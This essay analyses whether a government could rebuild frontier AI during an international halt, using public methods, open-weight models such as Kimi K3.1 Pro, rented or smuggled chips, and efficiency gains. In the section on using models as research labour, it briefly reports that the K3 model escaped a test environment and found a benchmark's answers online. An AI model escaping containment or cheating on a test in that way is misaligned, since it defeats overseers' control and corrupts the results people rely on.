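If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and the model gets 4 out of 16 right, the average score is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a rare success affects the model more than a common failure does. If all 16 answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

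The method is short enough to explain in a paragraph, but copying it did not reproduce DeepSeek's result. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes an attempt using Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, after training the same model. The *DAPO* team's first run with the published algorithm scored 30. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left out important details, and other groups had also had trouble reproducing DeepSeek's results.

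The team found that the model's answers quickly became too similar, so it stopped exploring new approaches. The standard algorithm limits how much each update can raise a word's probability. With the usual setting, a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent in one update, while a word that is already likely faces no effective limit. The team relaxed the upper limit. It also replaced the flat penalty for answers that ran past the length limit with one that rose gradually as they approached it. It gave each word in a long answer more weight and discarded questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. The last change alone raised the score from 42 to 50. The final system beat DeepSeek's result with half as many training steps, and the team released its code and about 17,000 training problems.

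This took about two months from R1's release. The missing details delayed a strong team but did not stop it, and the next team could download them. However, the team repeated only the last stage of training, for mathematics, on a model much smaller than R1. Alibaba had already paid for the pretraining, which uses most of the computation.

Many other reproductions depended on R1 itself. Zhang and colleagues describe projects that collected R1's written reasoning, in sets of about 1,000 to 1.4 million examples, and trained smaller models to imitate it. One of these, Light-R1, scored 73.0 on AIME 2024, against 72.6 for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained the same way. Imitation worked very well, but it required access to a finished model, so its success is poor evidence of what a rebuilder could do with papers and code alone.

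### What the leading laboratories no longer publish

The newest methods are the hardest to find in public. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method. *DAPO* criticizes a similar lack of disclosure about o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that preceded R1. According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, companies now withhold research that they might once have shared.

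Google DeepMind, whose parent company published the transformer, has also become more restrictive. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists said stricter vetting had made it harder to publish. The company now delays papers by six months if it considers them strategically important. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," a remark quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

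A six-month delay is short, and departing staff also take secrets with them. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) reports that, of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge among the leading companies but help a rebuilder that cannot hire such people much less.

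It is harder to establish how much the secrets matter. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and estimated how much of the variation came from training computation, progress shared across the field, and the company that built the model. The company accounted for 14 to 18 percent. Among the best models, computation accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance.

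This suggests that a rebuilder with plenty of chips could get close to the frontier without knowing the leaders' secrets. But among smaller models, some companies were up to 61 times as efficient as others, and a rebuilder with few chips would most need whatever made them so efficient.

The company effect measures secrecy only roughly, because it also includes good data, skilled engineers and help from other models during training. Mertens and colleagues found large differences even between models from the same company. Their data end in March 2025, so they can't show how much companies have gained from methods developed since then. I take the study as evidence that secrets used to matter less than chips at the frontier, but I would be wary of applying its percentages to the newest models.

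Scher suggests, in passing and without a calculation, that public methods are "perhaps several months behind the frontier". This is plausible given how quickly others reproduced parts of R1. Scher adds that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge, and that governments may already have obtained some of them.

A rebuilder who is several months behind may need longer than that to catch up. The public field normally catches up because thousands of people work on the same problems, with large clusters for testing, and many of them publish. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that followers could be slowed substantially by secret innovations but would still catch up in the long run if some progress remained shared. A halt that restricted research would also try to stop that shared progress.

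Scher guesses that under a treaty, effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress were proportional to effort, closing a six-month gap would then take 5 to 50 years. It could take much less time, because much of today's research has nothing to do with rediscovering rivals' methods, and a government could assign its best people to the missing methods, steal those methods, or use existing AI systems to do much of the work.

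For papers and code, premise 2 depends heavily on the capability level. A rebuilder trying to match a well-documented model such as DeepSeek-V3 could find most of the methods in published work and would mainly lack data, chips and experienced staff. A rebuilder trying to match the best closed model on the day of the halt would also have to rediscover an unknown number of recent methods, some of which it could test only with a large cluster.

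## What released weights give someone rebuilding frontier AI

Someone with released weights can skip the training they would still have to do with only papers and code. In early December 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Moonshot launched the model on its own service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November.

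### Running a model and training it further

To run a language model, a computer loads the weights into its chips' memory and calculates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, the same number as K3, and uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese technology site ITHome. Like K3, it needs data-centre chips.

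People with less hardware can run smaller models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year (*Open-weight models*).

Holders can also fine-tune a model for a particular job. One variant takes less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. A government could fine-tune a model on its own programming tools or the layout of its own computer cluster. Holders can remove a model's safeguards as well.

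A more ambitious holder of the weights can continue the training, as Moonshot AI did with its own Kimi K3. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. Moonshot used reinforcement learning, the kind of training that taught R1 to reason, on tasks from hundreds of fields. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding jobs, K3 scored 55.95 percent and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 percent. ITHome reports that K3.1 Pro also did better on an outside ranking, Agent Arena, which uses signals from people's real working sessions with AI agents. It put K3 0.9 percent above the average model and K3.1 Pro 5.1 percent above it.

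Moonshot published K3's weights in July. From then on, anyone else with a copy could have started from the same base, but they would have needed enough chips and had to write or buy the training tasks.

### Using a model as research labour

A rebuilder can also use a released model to read papers, write training code, run experiments and look for faults. Open-weight models are now good enough at long technical tasks for this to matter.

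In one internal test, Moonshot AI had K3.1 Pro build a simulation of a walking human from an open-source anatomical model with 402 muscle components. Over 167 assignments, K3.1 Pro ran experiments, read the results and revised the controller. The simulated human collapsed within seconds at first, but by the end it walked for 11.2 seconds. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model also corrected 36 errors in calculations about the shoulder muscles. Maier calls this an illustrative anecdote rather than a measurement, which is fair, since Moonshot chose which test to describe. But a lot of AI research consists of the same cycle of running an experiment, finding the fault and trying again.

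Epoch AI ran a controlled test on a different open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The model used security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Few programmers can do this, and they are expensive to hire.

A rough calculation shows how much labour one machine could supply. A model performs about two operations per active weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition, so K3.1 Pro needs about 2.1 × 10^11 operations per token. Suppose the rebuilder compresses it to fit on a server with eight H200 chips, as QuantTrio did with K3. The server can in theory perform about 8 × 10^15 operations per second. At a tenth of that speed, it would produce:

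8 × 10^14 ÷ (2.1 × 10^11) ≈ 3,800 tokens per second.

That would run about 75 agents at 50 tokens per second each. The one-tenth figure is an assumption, and memory limits could reduce the number of agents considerably. Still, the agents on one server could do a lot of reading and programming around the clock.

This labour needs supervision. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 escaped from a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online. A model that cheats on a benchmark may also cheat on an experiment, and a rebuilder could waste months on a false result. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from its own work and concluded that they could not yet automate the organisation. A released model replaces some of the skilled people whom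 papers and code can't supply, but the rebuilder still needs staff who can tell good research from bad.

### Why a released model can improve after release

The weights in a downloaded file don't change by themselves, but people find better ways to use them. One example is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained it with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly ten times as much as DeepSeek later used for R1. Yet Llama 3.1 405B scored 128 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, while the May 2025 version of R1 scored 140.

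Part of R1's advantage came from its better base model, DeepSeek-V3, which scored 132. DeepSeek then trained that model to reason by writing out a long chain of working, checking it and trying other approaches before answering. This training took roughly another 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute DeepSeek had already used, and accounts for most of the rise from 132 to 140.

When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, no one had published a method for training a model to reason this well. DeepSeek published one six months later, and anyone who had kept Llama's weights could then apply it to them. Nvidia cut Llama 3.1 405B down to 253 billion weights, trained the result to reason, and released it in April 2025. Llama and DeepSeek-V3 may gain different amounts from this training, because reinforcement learning usually works better on a stronger base model.

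Better software around a model can also improve its results without any training. An agent needs a program, often called a harness, that passes it files, runs its commands and returns the results. Maier points out that Moonshot ran most of K3.1 Pro's tests inside Claude Code, a harness from its competitor Anthropic. A rebuilder who later writes a better harness could get better results from the same weights.

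Tests on release day can therefore understate what a model will eventually do. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would limit this growth by capping further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek's reasoning training used about six times that much. Repeating it secretly on sixteen H100s would take more than a year at the speed assumed earlier. A model the size of K3.1 Pro would not fit in those chips' memory, even at 4 bits per weight. The treaty would slow the rise in usable capability but not stop it, because smaller improvements would stay under the cap and better harnesses would need no training.

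### What the weights leave out

Anyone can read a released model's structure from the configuration file that comes with it. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports from K3's file that 69 of the model's 93 layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text so far, and the other 24 can look back over all of it. This arrangement saves memory on long documents, and a rebuilder can copy it exactly.

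The file does not record how Moonshot arrived at the numbers. It does not list the training texts, the order in which Moonshot used them, or the settings that Moonshot tried and abandoned. A user can sometimes get a model to repeat passages it has memorised, but cannot recover the whole collection. A government that builds on such a model therefore cannot fully check it for hidden behaviour, a risk that Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* raises.

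Some developers publish part of the missing material. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot released K3 with a technical report, fast low-level programs for the attention calculation, a library for moving data between chips, and tools for running agents at scale. These would save a rebuilder substantial engineering work. The launch post for K3.1 Pro contains much less information. Maier found nothing in it about the training data or the amount of computation, so the most specific explanation outsiders can give for the improvement is more and better reinforcement learning.

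The training tasks may be the most valuable part that Moonshot did not release. Reinforcement learning needs problems of the right difficulty, a safe environment for attempting them, and a reliable way to score each attempt. Moonshot built a shared platform just to check the quality of its tasks. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may also gain by training directly on user feedback. A secret project would have few users and therefore little of this feedback.

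Weights also aren't enough to build a much better successor. A larger model with a different structure needs its own pretraining, which requires data and many more chips. A rebuilder can shorten the work through distillation, which means training the new model on an existing model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be one reason K3 is weak at building cyberattacks.

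### How far released models trail closed ones

Someone who downloads the best open-weight model on the first day of a halt starts with capabilities that closed models reached some months earlier. Researchers call this delay the lag and have measured it in several ways.

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed and open-weight models since January 2023 and found that open-weight models matched closed models' scores on its index an average of 3.5 months later, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as a match when its score was not significantly lower. By that standard, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. The lag varied a lot, and Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

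Epoch AI used a slightly different method for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted the closed model as not significantly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. The average lag was four months. The average difference in score was 8 points (90 percent interval 7 to 11), about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

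The 5 percent rule is lenient, since an open-weight model can pass it while probably still being worse. Epoch AI calculated that the lag would rise to six months if the open-weight model had to score higher.

*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found larger gaps. It uses nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. For each benchmark, it measures the time from when a closed model first passes a set score, such as 50 percent, to when an open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. About 110 such measurements gave a current lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

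Raschka's figures are more recent and concern individual models. For each open-weight release, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since Fable 5.1 reached that level. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, K3 was 95 days behind, and R1 was 130 days behind, the same interval as in the LessWrong analysis.

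*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In AISI's tests, the lag was greater on longer tasks. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow exercises, but only one from November 2025 on simulated networks that require a long series of steps.

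### Why the estimates differ

The choice of test probably matters most. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public benchmark, and some of the questions may get into its training data by accident. If this happens more with open-weight models than with closed ones, public benchmarks will make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and gives this as a likely reason.

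Some of the gap on private tests may be measurement error, however. Private testers often use outside hosting companies so that the model's developer never sees the questions, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. *How far behind are open models* also warns that OpenAI had access to some questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised closed models' scores and exaggerated the lag.

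Results for a single model can diverge widely, as they did for K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 at launch on another Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. In Agent Arena, it ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall. The index score suggests almost no lag, but the Agent Arena ranking, which is based on more than 17,500 real working sessions, suggests that a dozen closed models were more useful in practice.

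The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the subject tested. When British and American government evaluators had models attack a simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and the best US models completed 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Benchmarks also go out of date. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* combined scores for the models of 2024, and by those scores DeepSeek-V3 drew roughly level with GPT-4o that December, about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

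Private tests and long tasks are probably the better guides for rebuilding frontier AI, because research is long work on problems that aren't in any benchmark. That favours a lag of six to ten months over the three-month figure. But most of the private-test data predate K3.1 Pro, which may have narrowed the gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. That is a lag of roughly five months on long tasks, from June to the release of the weights in November.

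The studies also compare only models that outsiders can test. A closed developer may finish a model months before releasing it, or withhold it for safety or competitive reasons. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself from start to finish. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind about five months later. Outsiders could measure that lag only because Anthropic had announced its model. If a company keeps a model secret, outsiders date its abilities too late and underestimate the lag.

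If a leading company's best internal model were three months ahead of its best public one (an invented figure), K3.1 Pro's measured lag of three months would become six months when compared with the internal model. Moonshot may also have better unreleased models, which would narrow the gap between the two companies but would not help a rebuilder, who can download only what Moonshot has published.

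### Removing dangerous material before release

A developer could try to publish a model that is useful to most people but less so for a dangerous purpose. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro. As the company increased post-training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, though nobody had set out to teach it this. Maier reports that Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before the open release, Moonshot removed such material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

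Moonshot then tested versions of the model with and without the removal. For each task, the model received the source code and compiled version of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The programs included the Linux kernel, and their usual defences were switched on. The version trained on everything solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. K3 had solved 33.3 percent, according to Constantin.

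The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The released model still matched a closed model from June in AISI's tests. This is most likely because exploiting a program draws mostly on skills any good programmer needs, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it fails. Moonshot kept the material that teaches those skills because its customers want them.

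Moonshot says it did not want an open-weight model to extend the frontier of what AI can do in cybersecurity, but it did not aim to make K3.1 Pro harmless. It says the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, a comparison that rests on Moonshot's own test and that outsiders can't check.

This filtering changes little for a rebuilder. Rebuilding takes programming, mathematics and patience with experiments, all of which Moonshot left in. A more cautious developer could instead remove papers and code about training AI models, but that would probably work less well than removing hacking material, because machine-learning research shares even more with ordinary programming and statistics. The rebuilder could also restore the missing knowledge by giving the model research papers, which are public. K3.1 Pro can take in about a million tokens at once, enough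 for dozens of papers.

### What a rebuilder would hold in December 2026

Suppose a halt begins in December 2026, and on the first day a government outside it decides to rebuild frontier AI. The government has one server with eight H200 chips and a small team of programmers, but it has never trained a large model. The table below lists what it could take from public sources and what it would still lack.

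| | What the government could hold on the first day | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Finished models | K3.1 Pro, Amazon's Ergo, GLM-5.3 and many older models | Claude Fable 5.2, other closed models and anything unreleased |
| Design | The structure of every open-weight model, and K3's technical report | The structure of the closed models |
| Software | Megatron-LM, the DAPO code, and K3's attention programs and communication library | The leading companies' internal training systems |
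| Data | The complete data for the OLMo models and DAPO's 17,000 mathematics problems | The data and training tasks behind K3.1 Pro, and feedback from users |
| Methods | Published research, perhaps several months behind the frontier | The newest unpublished methods |
| Labour | Its own programmers and perhaps several dozen AI agents | People who have run a large training run |
| Chips | One server, enough to run a compressed model | The clusters needed to train a new one |

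The finished models are the most valuable entry. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro is level with Claude Fable 5.1 as of 1 September 2026. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, and Ergo is level with Claude Fable 5, which the US government ordered Anthropic in June to withhold from all foreigners. At least by that index, the government in this example could have the equivalent of Fable 5 within a day. If the gap on private tests is still 8 to 10 months, its models would perform more like the closed models of early 2026 on unfamiliar work.

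The data entry is weaker than it looks because OLMo 2 13B, which comes with a complete recipe, is a small model. The Allen Institute trained it with about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The government would have Llama's finished weights, but not full instructions for training it.

With weights, as with papers and code, whether premise 2 holds depends on which model the government wants to match. If it wants a model as good as the public frontier of mid-2026, it already has one and only needs to run it. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368 on Raschka's index, 31 points above K3.1 Pro. To close that gap, the government would have to train K3.1 Pro further. It has the weights and some of the software for this, but not the tasks or the chips. If a leading company had kept a better model to itself, the government would not know what score it had to reach.

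## Who could rebuild frontier AI from public knowledge

Premise 3 is that many actors could get the things a rebuilder needs but cannot find in public. For the newest models, these are mainly chips, recent methods, training tasks and people who have managed a large training run. How hard they are to get depends on who wants them, how good the new model has to be, and how soon it has to be ready.

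A claim about reconstitution capacity must therefore specify an actor, a capability level and a deadline. "Brazil could rebuild frontier AI" has no definite meaning without a level and a date. With one server of eight H200 chips, Brazil's government could match the best open-weight model within days, but it would need about a thousand years to perform the 10^26 operations of a very large training run.

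Rebuilding frontier AI from public knowledge also requires the resources to use that knowledge. Anyone can download Megatron-LM, but only an organisation with thousands of chips can use it to train a model at that scale. For two years after the GPT-3 paper was published, only well-funded companies and their partners built comparable models.

### Where the chips are

Chips are the easiest of the missing items to count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for everyone else. The American share was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78 percent, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

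Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large AI data centres were running or under construction in July 2026, and that China had three of the top 60. Together the data centres amount to about 12 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on how many H100 chips would do the same work. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

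A data centre can be subject to the power of both the government where it is located and the government of its owner's home country. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record where the companies involved are based and where the work takes place. Swiss companies have nine recorded positions, but only one recorded activity takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link proves government control. In an emergency, though, a government could seize foreign-owned servers on its territory.

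Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, which let Epoch AI track them through customs records. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would rely on this concentration to track new chips, and would look for existing ones through inspections, monitoring of electricity use and rewards for informants.

Smuggling shows the limits of this kind of tracking. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. The industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that their own data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China.

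A halt would probably make smuggling harder, because China would be enforcing the rules instead of benefiting from violations. But even the low estimate is 18,000 times the 16 H100s that the treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring.

### How many chips a training run takes

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 percent of that speed is a reasonable assumption. In a year of about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, sixteen H100s would perform:

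16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

At this rate, the treaty's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about five years to reach, and 10^26 FLOP would take about five hundred. The earlier figure of two years for 10^24 FLOP assumes 2.5 times the speed, which a skilled team might reach with less precise 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed, 10^26 FLOP would still take two centuries.

The level of 10^26 operations is useful because it is close to what current frontier models need for training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of training compute had usually been too high.

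The table shows how many H100s a rebuilder would need for one training run at 40 percent utilization. The costs are based on the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s and exclude buildings, electricity and staff.

| Size of run | To finish in one year | To finish in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 chips, $2.5 million | 16 chips, $500,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 chips, $25 million | 160 chips, $5 million |
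| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 chips, $250 million | 1,600 chips, $50 million |

These numbers support premise 3 more than the concentration of chips would suggest. The world had 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so 8,000 is about one in 2,000 of them. Many governments and large companies could afford $250 million.

A rebuilder needs computing power for experiments and failed runs as well as for the final training run. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, though he thinks better algorithms have contributed more than larger runs to recent progress. A rebuilder would also lack some of Anthropic's methods. If public methods are six months behind Anthropic's, and the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of three to six each year, then matching a Claude model trained with 10^26 operations would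 take 1.7 to 2.4 times as much computation.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A rebuilder could rent chips instead of buying them. According to Epoch AI, the leading frontier companies probably use less than half of all AI computing power, and cloud providers rent much of the rest to anyone who pays. One H100 at 40 percent utilization would take about 700,000 hours to perform 10^24 operations. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $1.7 million, and 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million.

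Until November 2026, US export controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they could not legally buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, decided in 2009 that they did not cover cloud computing and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on restricted Nvidia chips rented in Malaysia, for example.

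The new rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits on shipping chips. A seller now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence. Sellers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

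The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. A Chinese company that rented slightly fewer could perform 10^24 operations in about 38 days but would need more than ten years for 10^26. It might try to divide a larger run among several providers, but the rule counts linked data centres as one, and training across unlinked ones is slow and difficult.

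The rule therefore makes it hard for a Chinese company to rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, but still allows smaller training runs. It doesn't restrict anyone from France or India who tries to rebuild frontier AI. It also depends on sellers knowing who the final customer is. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that sellers must now check for indirect ownership.

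A halt would need broader rules, and the draft treaty's monitoring of large clusters would also cover rented ones. Renting would be one of the easier routes to close, because providers keep records of their customers and five American companies own most of the chips.

### How better methods shorten the wait

The calculations so far hold algorithmic efficiency fixed. Better methods would shorten all of these times.

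Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen almost threefold a year. In a later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and a team of colleagues put the improvement at about sixfold a year. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until a 10^26 result needs only 10^24 operations is:

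*t* = ln 100 ÷ ln *r*.

This gives a wait of about 4.2 years at threefold and 2.6 years at sixfold. In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues gave a 95 percent range of one halving every 5 to 14 months, which would make the wait between under three years and nearly eight.

A group with sixteen H100s would finish soonest by waiting for better methods before it starts training. If training becomes *r* times more efficient each year and the group waits *w* years, the run takes 500 ÷ *r*^*w* years, so the total is *w* + 500 ÷ *r*^*w*. The shortest total is about 6.7 years if efficiency grows threefold each year and 4.4 years if it grows sixfold. One determined group could therefore complete a run that would take five hundred years if started now, and the treaty would leave its cluster unmonitored.

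Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute, has nearly 90 times fewer weights than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks, mostly because its developers selected the training data carefully. A few benchmarks are limited evidence of a model's overall ability, but because OLMo is fully open, others can copy the approach.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at their 10^24 limit will be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time any agreement on a halt takes effect. If governments took three or four years to agree, that limit might allow models as good as the best of 2026, so they would have to set it much lower.

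### Whether the gains would continue under a halt

Both estimates come from years when companies competed to improve their methods, published many of them, and tested new ones on ever larger clusters. A halt that restricted research would change all three conditions.

Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, the group with sixteen chips would need about 46 years at a tenth of the threefold rate, 31 years at a tenth of the sixfold rate, and well over a century at a hundredth of either. These totals depend on Scher's guess, but they show how much the case for premise 3 relies on other people continuing to do the research.

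Gains would also slow because nobody could legally train above 10^24 FLOP, so researchers could not easily discover more improvements that mainly help large models.

The sixfold figure may overstate how much better algorithms alone would help a secret group. It comes from comparing benchmark scores with training computation, so it includes everything else that raises scores, such as better data and more post-training. Some of these improvements require a commercial developer's budget.

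A government running its own secret research, however, would start with a backlog of published ideas that no one had yet combined. Progress in the first year or two of a halt could therefore be greater than Scher's percentages imply, even if it later became very slow.

### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. More actors can afford to train a model of a given quality (the access effect), and each actor can train a better model with the resources it already has (the performance effect).

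Suppose one developer can train a model with 10^24 FLOP and another can use 10^26, and a new method makes training ten times as efficient. The small developer can now get a result that used to take 10^25 FLOP. If models become dangerous at that level, one more developer can now build a dangerous model. But the large developer can now get a result that would have taken 10^27 FLOP, which no one had reached before. The small developer still has only a hundredth of the large one's computation, and if the method works better at large scale, its models fall further behind.

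Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest investors in computing will usually discover new capabilities first, and that governments should use the time before others catch up to prepare defences. The first conclusion is a problem for the claim that anyone could rebuild frontier AI, because as long as development continues, the frontier advances while followers approach it.

If the large developers halted, the performance effect would no longer advance the frontier, but the access effect would continue for as long as anyone improved the methods. Followers would then be trying to reach a fixed level of capability. Restrictions on research therefore matter more than they would if the only aim were to slow the leaders.

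### Skilled people, and AI that could replace them

Chips and methods are little use without people who can combine them. Scher's overall estimate is tens of thousands of relevant researchers, but the number depends on who is counted. It ranges from thousands, if only technical staff at the leading companies are included, to tens of millions, if every software engineer and every AI chip company employee is.

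The low end is probably more accurate for the hardest parts of the job, such as keeping a training run on thousands of chips from failing, which few people have had the chance to learn. The writer Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's data on notable models, attributes nearly all of the estimated computation for training frontier models to the United States and China. Anyone rebuilding elsewhere would have to recruit from those two countries, and under the draft treaty their governments would be interviewing people with these skills and watching for job offers.

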